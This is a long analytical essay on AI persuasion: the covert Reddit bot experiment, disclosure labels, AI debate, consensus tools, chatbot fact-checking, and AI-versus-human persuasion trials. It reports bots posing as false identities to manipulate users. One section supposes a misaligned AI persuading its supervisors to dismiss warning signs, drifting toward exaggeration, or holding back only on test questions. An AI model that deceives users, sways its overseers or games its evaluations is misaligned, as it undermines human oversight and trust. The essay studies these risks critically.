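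The bots invented identities for themselves. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape. Another wrote "as a Black man" critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 43% of these, the bot claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. A language model coded the comments, and the researchers checked samples of its coding by hand.

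When someone who works at a shelter reports what they have seen there, the report is evidence, and its value depends on the person having been there. The bots claimed false identities, so their personal stories were fabricated evidence, which counts as manipulation even when the conclusion is true. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 44% of the comments used a vivid case to suggest that something was common. Three-quarters cited an outside authority, while earlier studies found that most human replies on the forum made no claim to authority. That comparison is rough because the human replies came from other threads.

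The researchers reported that 18% of the personalized replies won a delta, compared with 17% of the replies based only on the post and 9% of those from the specially trained model. The rate for ordinary human comments was about 3%. By this measure, the personalized bot did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, added only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

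These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others were later deleted. If posters who disliked the replies deleted their posts more often, the remaining posts would overstate the bots' success. The researchers also didn't randomly assign human commenters to the same posts, so the gap between 3% and 18% may partly reflect which posts each group answered. A delta is also a public gesture in a forum that values open-mindedness, and nobody checked whether the changes in belief lasted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, add that some of the posters may have been bots themselves.

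The bots in the experiment argued against whatever opinion a person had posted, right or wrong, so the experiment did not test whether AI can promote truth. It matters here because it shows how the bots behaved when their operators chose replies for their likely success and did not require honesty about who was speaking.

#### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the researchers' defence, in which they apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but considered the subject important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They wrote that disclosing the AI would have made the study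 unfeasible.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but replied that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

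Reddit responded more harshly and banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The article also reports that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

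The university's later statements made its own role look smaller. The researchers' summary said the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but according to the university, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university also said the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began. Alpert and Adams write that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the team never sought approval for replies tailored to individuals. The researchers eventually offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and decided not to publish.

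The researchers had a serious scientific reason for secrecy. Paid survey volunteers know they are being watched, and researchers can't study undetected bots if they announce them. But other designs were available. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. A reader commenting on the article suggested asking the forum to consent to deceptive research in general, without saying when it would happen. The chance that members would refuse is a poor reason for not asking them.

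The damage also reaches people who never talked to one of the bots. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Secretly using bots to spread a true message would do the same harm, because hidden bots weaken members' trust in one another whichever side they argue.

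### What disclosure changes

A persuader promoting true beliefs would have a reason for secrecy only if honesty made it ineffective. In conversation, an AI label by itself seems to change very little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI notice. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of each group knew that they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group that saw no label remembered seeing one.

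Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found the same for written messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Calling the AI an "expert" also made no difference in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, but that description only hinted at a human. Of the participants who heard it, 45% clearly described their partner as human afterwards and 21% suspected an AI.

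Ballot and colleagues told a more definite lie, leading some participants to believe that they were discussing COVID-19 theories with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. These participants' confidence in the theory they discussed fell by about 6 points more than that of people who knew they were talking to an AI. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes to AI may have worsened since the earlier work.

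The true advantage of posing as human may be smaller than the study found. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was a person, but they had no such doubters to exclude from the group who knew they were talking to an AI. The excluded participants had started with similar levels of belief, but people who doubt a false identity may also be harder to persuade.

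Labels seem to matter more when they give people new information. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-generated image reduced belief in the image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, small but clear effects. People scrolling past a picture may not know how it was made, while chatbot users usually know they are using an AI. The pattern isn't perfect, since a review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

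A labelled AI persuader seems to keep most of its effect in conversation, so honest operators have little to gain from hiding that it is AI. Where posing as human does help, as it did with COVID-19 theories, the extra persuasion comes from the lie and is hard to credit to the evidence. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, also found that a bot widened the range of arguments people made in group discussion, even when it was disclosed as AI.

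The same finding is a reason to doubt that labels will protect the public, because a label that leaves a good persuader's influence intact probably does the same for a bad one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with stronger wording on an AI that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the system slightly less and rate it as less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

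#### Disclosing the aim

Telling people what an AI has been instructed to do can reduce its persuasive effect much more than telling them that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

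This seems to conflict with the DebunkBot research, in which warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no real difference. People may resist a political campaign more than a fact-check. The difference may also arise because the British participants learned both that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that its operator had told it to hide this. Most people would be suspicious of anyone who hid that aim. A debunking chatbot that hid nothing might lose much less of its effect, but no experiment has yet separated the two explanations.

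In a public deployment, users could also leave before the AI had said anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to stay for at least two rounds, but an ordinary user could leave after reading the disclosure. An operator who cares about consent has to accept losing these users, because disclosure is partly meant to let people choose to leave.

Disclosure of this kind encourages people to resist whatever the persuader argues, whether it is true or false, so it doesn't help them tell truth from falsehood. It is valuable because it lets people decide how to treat the conversation. An operator that believes in respecting its audience would have to disclose its aims even if doing so left people with somewhat less accurate beliefs.

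### Could a persuasive AI sway its supervisors?

People who work on AI safety have a further reason for restraint, which would apply even if every user gave full consent. Developers train language models partly by rewarding the replies that people prefer. They can easily ask someone whether a reply was convincing, but checking whether it was correct may take an expert hours, and on some questions nobody knows how to check. Training that relies on whether people were convinced can therefore make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, even if nobody intended this.

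An AI that promotes true beliefs through persuasion is especially exposed to this problem because its purpose is to change beliefs. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a debunking bot and keeps the one that most reduces belief in a false claim. Nine versions are accurate, and each lowers belief by 12 points. The tenth exaggerates a little and lowers it by 14, so it is chosen. The team can't tell from the score whether a version explained better or exaggerated, so someone has to check the facts separately. A system for countering misinformation could drift toward exaggeration this way while everyone involved believed they were serving the truth.

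The danger grows when the model's audience includes the people responsible for controlling it. Before releasing a model, a company relies on staff to question it, read its work and judge its explanations. If the model had acquired goals that its developers didn't intend, its persuasiveness could help it explain away the warning signs. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have strong incentives to believe such an AI, which makes the usual picture of a pushy salesman misleading. The main question is whether people notice when something it tells them is off, and whether they care enough about the truth to pursue it.

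An AI with good intentions could also do harm by being persuasive and wrong. Moral philosophy has no agreed test of correctness like the line-by-line checking of a mathematical proof, so a model trained to satisfy expert readers might learn to produce arguments that philosophers find compelling, whether or not they are correct. If people based large and permanent decisions on its conclusions, they might not discover a mistake in time.

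McKenna doubts that AI will ever be vastly more persuasive than people. Human beings are good at noticing signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which may be why most propaganda and advertising has modest effects. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI will become irresistible, but it is less reassuring about supervisors. An assistant that has been right a thousand times shows few signs of untrustworthiness, and trusting it will usually be reasonable. The case against AI persuasion also doesn't depend on superhuman skill. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite studies in which leading models already match or outperform human persuaders, and wrongly convincing a supervisor once, about something important, may be enough to cause harm.

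#### Training AI to be correct but unpersuasive

One possible remedy is to train AI to be unusually good at reaching correct answers and unusually bad at convincing people of wrong ones. Developers could start with questions whose answers they can prove. The model would argue for an answer, a person would judge the argument, and the training would penalize the model whenever the person accepted an answer known to be false. By contrast, training usually rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a convincing correct one.

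The method works only when someone already knows the answer, and nobody knows the answers to the most worrying questions. A model might learn to avoid persuasive errors in mathematics and still produce them in ethics. It might also learn to recognize the test questions and hold back its persuasive skill only on those, giving its supervisors a false sense of safety.

An AI's ability to persuade people of true claims may not be separable from its ability to persuade them of false ones. Clear examples and well-chosen comparisons help people understand true claims, but they also make false claims easier to believe. An AI that was poor at persuasion in general might fail to convince its supervisors of something surprising but correct, such as a flaw in their safety test. A remedy would have to weaken only the AI's ability to persuade people of false claims, and no one has shown how to do that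 across every subject.

Supporters of debunking have a good reply to the safety argument as a whole. DebunkBot ran on an ordinary commercial model that DebunkBot's makers had not specially trained to persuade, so shutting DebunkBot down would leave the model just as persuasive. The safety argument is therefore much stronger against training models to change minds than against using existing ones to answer false claims.

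A public debunking bot that records people's beliefs before and after each conversation collects the data a developer would need to train a more persuasive model, and others could reuse that training for any cause. An operator who takes the safety argument seriously could still run the bot, but would have to restrict access to those records and not use them to make it more persuasive.

### The cost of refraining

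The strongest objection to restraint is that if scrupulous organisations give up AI persuasion, only people who lie will use it. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on the forum suggested AI had written their bots' comments, and they warned that hostile groups could use similar networks to sway public opinion. Reddit did detect some of the accounts, and Alpert and Adams report that it had removed 21 of the 34.

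This is a strong reason to act against dishonest persuaders, but it only partly supports using truthful ones. An honest bot on a website doesn't stop a dishonest one on a forum, and the people fooled on the forum may never visit the website. Better detection by platforms would help everyone on the forum, including people who would never talk to a debunking bot. The argument is weaker still as a defence of covert methods. The Zurich team also cited the threat from malicious bots, but its own bots gave people more reason for distrust.

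Supporters also point out that declining to argue is a choice with consequences. Suppose a parent repeats a false claim about a vaccine to a chatbot, and it replies only that opinions differ. The parent may conclude that the question is open and leave their child unvaccinated. A developer who designed the chatbot to answer this way can't claim to have had no influence. The same is true of false claims about contrails, though much less is at stake.

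This reply defeats a policy of silence, but most opponents of AI persuaders don't need to defend one. An AI can tell the parent that the claim is false and explain the evidence without having the parent's agreement as its goal. It would answer further questions, admit what is uncertain and stop when asked. Refraining from persuasion only rules out designing the system around changing the person's mind and judging it by how often it succeeds.

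The DebunkBot team's own results suggest that this restraint may do little to reduce an AI's effectiveness during a conversation, since an AI that offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade also lowered false beliefs. The larger drawback is that a system that waits for questions can't help people who never ask, such as a parent who is already certain of the answer. A persuader can reach that parent only by starting a conversation they didn't request.

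## The case for AI that informs without taking a side

An AI that only informs people can set out the arguments on both sides, answer questions or make sources easier to check. By helping people weigh evidence, it could be useful even when nobody yet knows which side is right, whereas an AI that persuades does good only if its operator has picked the right side.

Supporters of this approach also want people to get better at judging claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI weakened belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. A person who gives up the chemtrail theory after talking to an AI may be almost as likely as before to believe the next false rumour.

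### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In AI debate, two copies of a language model argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so the debater with the true answer should usually win. Researchers normally compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer and is right only half the time.

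In some early trials, including those by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But a judge who can't see the text has much to learn from anyone who has read it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

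Public controversies are a harder test because people already have opinions about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views. They judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either side. A session took about 11 minutes.

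Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a lone adviser, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and people with mainstream views each gained about 7 points from debate. The paper also reports a 15.2-point benefit for people with mainstream views, but that figure compares debate with the lone adviser, which had made that group less accurate. Debate also brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

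#### How debate compares with one-sided argument

The debunking trials measured how far belief moved on a scale, so their results can't be compared directly with a share of correct answers. The study by Rahman and colleagues does allow a comparison, because the AI happened to be arguing for the truth in about half of the lone-adviser sessions. Those sessions amount to a small trial of using AI to persuade people of the truth.

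Combining the paper's figures for those sessions gives a rise in accuracy from about 62% to 84%. That is a gain of 22 points, three times the gain from debate. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell from about 61% to 37%. If an adviser is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the expected gain in points is therefore:

22*p* − 23.5(1 − *p*)

This exceeds debate's 7 points once *p* passes about two-thirds. An operator who was right nine times in ten would gain about 17 points on average, though people would lose more than 23 points on the claim the operator got wrong. The estimate is rough because it rests on a few hundred sessions and the researchers chose claims that non-experts find difficult. It suggests that one-sided argument is more accurate when the operator is reliably right, as with contrails, and that debate is safer when experts are unsure.

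#### Stronger debaters and panels of judges

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Among people who judged alone and answered the question under debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve among those who heard a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

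The gain from debate is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. Accuracy began below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate also seemed to help people answer related questions that the AIs had not argued about, but this could have been due to chance.

Combining individual answers into group votes raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised it to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A platform could therefore show a debate to several readers and publish their combined verdict without asking them to agree, though on questions like these the verdict would still be wrong about a third of the time.

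### Helping a group find common ground

Many public disagreements are partly about values, so no judge can simply check who is right. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine for such disagreements and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK.

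First, about five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system then uses those predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election in which everyone's vote has equal weight.

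According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, the system repeats this process to produce four winning drafts, which the real participants rank. They write criticisms of the top draft, the system revises it, and they vote again. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another directly.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants who received some instruction and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than professional mediators. Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 points on average, measured as the larger side's percentage of the group minus the smaller side's. A group split four to one, for example, scores 80 − 20, or 60. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's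 opinions did not converge, but human mediators seem to have raised agreement about as much as the AI did.

A system that seeks agreement could easily give minority views too little weight. Tessler and colleagues estimated that the first drafts of the statements weighted minority views in proportion to the minority's size, which averaged 29% of a group. After the criticism stage, that weight rose to 36%. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

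The machine can change opinions without having a side to promote. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused such shifts. If they are right, the deliberation served its purpose, because people changed their minds in response to one another's views.

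However, the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If most of a group believed in chemtrails, the machine could draft a statement that treated the spraying as real and that everyone accepted. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the original design deliberately left out information quality. They suggest adding an AI that helps people learn about the topic and test their assumptions before the group meets. They also warn that such help could amount to "cooking the books" if it silenced minority views or led people to a predetermined conclusion.

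Some critics reject the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

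Other tools interfere less with what people conclude. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each heated political conversation an assistant that suggested optional rewordings. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and neither side's policy positions changed. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI guided people through their own views before a group discussion. The most extreme members of these groups ended up closer together than in groups without the AI, but overall opinion moved no further than in those groups, which suggests that the AI wasn't steering anyone.

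### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

AI debates and mediated groups exist mostly in experiments, but people already publicly ask chatbots to check claims. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X. These bots do give verdicts, but only on questions people ask, and their operators don't have to choose the answers beforehand.

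A debunking bot can only argue against claims, while a checking bot can also confirm them. This matters because people often doubt things that are true. *Fact-check?* reports that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. When the researchers checked a sample with Perplexity, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Under X's rules, Community Notes can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate.

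Grok's answers match those of professional fact-checkers only somewhat more than half the time, but the professionals often disagree too. In an early version of the study by Renault and colleagues, which used 100 posts, Grok's public replies matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time, and fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* cites later figures from 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with one another (57.9% versus 59.3%). Some of the disagreement probably comes from posts that mix fact and opinion. But Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so at least one of them must have misled its users about those posts.

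The subject and the product make a large difference:

- **Voting rules.** ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers about US elections 89% of the time, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3.
- **Foreign propaganda.** NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots coped well but that the AI summaries on search pages did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.
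- **Breaking news.** Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found several errors when it put questions to chatbots just before publishing its own checks. Some models said that footage came from Iran or Israel when it didn't.

Better sources may improve AI fact-checking more than better models would. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test in which models had to choose among fine-grained accuracy ratings. They did poorly even with web search, but improved when researchers gave them high-quality evidence. Automated checking therefore depends partly on the human fact-checkers it might replace.

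#### Do people accept the answers?

An accurate fact-check is useful only if it changes what people believe. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw a language model's fact-checks of political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

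Newer results are better. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. A 2025 post on the LSE USAPP blog describes an experiment in which fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with misinformation, especially when an AI did the checking.

Partisans seem to care which AI checks a claim. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when Renault and colleagues told them it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. On X, Grok's users are more likely to be Republican and Perplexity's more likely to be Democratic. If each party settles on its own fact-checker, people may come to treat an unwelcome verdict as the other side's opinion.

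### Tools for checking the chatbot itself

People who rely on a chatbot's answer also need a way to catch its mistakes. In *Fact-check?*, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, which users can't evaluate, and the rest offered no evidence.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a checking tool would make people more careful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the study for Penn State University. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave a false answer, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

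Some participants also saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had an optional button for checking the answer, and some had to press a button before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and only about half of those with the optional button did. People who were already suspicious may have been the most likely to press it, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was.

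The design is also a limited test of judgment because every participant received a false answer, so more doubt was always an improvement. A button that made people equally suspicious of good medical advice would have done just as well. To show that a checking tool helps people judge, researchers would have to include true answers and find that people who checked them still trusted them.

### Can AI inform without favouring a side?

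Presenting two sides can make a settled question look open. A staged debate about chemtrails would give the spraying theory a fluent advocate and as much time as the evidence against it. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected about 43% of the initially wrong answers among people with mainstream views, but it also overturned about 13% of their initially right ones.

At those rates, debating a false claim before 100 people, 90 of whom already reject it, would turn about 12 people towards the claim and only about 4 away from it. Debate would raise accuracy only if fewer than about three-quarters of the audience were already right. The damage from debating a familiar falsehood would probably be smaller, because the claims in the study were difficult and people change their answers to difficult questions for many reasons. Even when a lone adviser argued for the correct answer, about 9% of the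 correct answers in this group became wrong.

Defenders of AI that informs can reply that it doesn't have to give each side equal time and can say plainly when the evidence points one way. That answers the objection about false balance, but someone then has to judge which questions are settled. An operator who takes this approach loses part of debate's advantage, which is that nobody has to choose the right answer beforehand.

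Even an AI that takes no side has to select its facts, and the selection can be slanted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an audit of a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced the slant to one part of X's instructions to the model. Users who thought they were getting background information were also being nudged towards one side. In the paper's mathematical model, small biases like this can grow as they pass through a social network.

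No design removes this problem, but some make it easier to notice. In a debate, each AI has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. Participants in the Habermas Machine can object to a draft and vote against it. A chatbot that links to its sources lets readers look for missing facts, though the Penn State results suggest that many won't. The operator's aim also matters, because leaving out an awkward fact may help an operator who wants agreement but is a failure for one who wants to inform people.

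A harder problem is that this approach may do least for the people who are most mistaken. They have little reason to ask Grok about a claim they already believe or to press a button that checks it. Debate helps them only partly. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, it corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those held with high confidence. Carro and colleagues saw a similar tendency, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. By contrast, when a lone adviser in the COVID-19 study argued for the truth, it corrected about 75% of the wrong answers it argued against.

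The sceptics in that study still gained as much from debate as everyone else. Some confident believers might also agree to watch a debate but refuse to talk to a bot built to change their minds, though these trials didn't test that. An operator could switch to one-sided argument to correct more of these believers, but this is risky because lone advisers arguing for the wrong answer talked people out of about half of the correct answers they argued against.

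## How far AI persuasion moves people, and how long it lasts

One-sided argument by an AI can do little good or harm if it barely changes minds, or if the change disappears within weeks. In experiments, AI now changes minds more than expert human persuaders do, but most of the change fades within a year. There is much less evidence that AI changes many minds outside experiments.

### Contests between AI and people

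Until recently, AI had no clear lead over human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

Results varied across the seven studies far more than chance would explain, and many of the tests now look dated. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message with no conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the generations before GPT-4. Together, the choice of model, the topic and the presence of a conversation accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. With only twelve results, some of that fit may be due to chance, and Hölbling and colleagues found none of the three factors significant when they examined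 each alone.

Their search for studies ended in May 2025. The most thorough comparison since then is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It covers four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuaders included six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by supplying information.

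The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | About the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
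| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | Members of the same group after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had several advantages. They chose the policy positions themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. Their coaching tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

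Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 separate estimates for individual laypeople and debaters, and the highest was 4 points below the AI's average effect. The AI was also the most persuasive on all ten policies. Among participants who began opposed to a position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

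The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only in a version of the experiment that held it to roughly their speed and length, where the gap fell to 0.0 points. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. Word for word, the AI argued about as well as a prepared champion, so its lead came from saying far more.

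Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this advantage to the number of checkable claims the AI makes per conversation, which the limits on speed and length cut from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well their partner understood them fell by about half as much.

The same pattern appeared across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

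An R² calculated from 13 group averages is higher than one calculated from individual people would be, because individual reactions vary much more. The limits on the AI also changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

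The debunking research complicates this explanation. In the version of the *Just the facts* experiment that kept the AI's answers short, the AI made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, and belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as usual. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the British experiments, where cutting claims by two-thirds reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points. If the reduction depends on the proportion of claims removed, cutting a third should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, which is close to the smallest reduction the debunking experiment could have ruled out. A debunking AI could probably say somewhat less without becoming much less persuasive, and its claims would be easier to check.

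Part of AI's advantage in persuasion may come from people arguing back less. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

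Ballot and colleagues found the opposite with COVID-19 conspiracy theories, where arguments were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human. Tomaino's participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People may be less resistant to an AI's arguments when little is at stake than when their health or identity is involved.

### From opinions to donations

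People who change their answers on a rating scale may not change what they do, so the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

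In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving. The participants had also just received the money, which probably made it easier to give away. The experiment shows that AI can affect a real choice immediately after a conversation, but not that it could persuade someone to set up a monthly payment.

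We also can't infer an AI's effect on beliefs from its effect on donations. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the donation experiment, the AI gave concrete facts about what a gift would achieve. A debunking bot that weakens a belief about vaccines might therefore need to do something different to get anyone to book an appointment, such as explaining how.

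### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to answer the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Immediately after talking with the AI, their opinions had shifted by 12.9 points. By the follow-up, only 1.9 points of that shift remained, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

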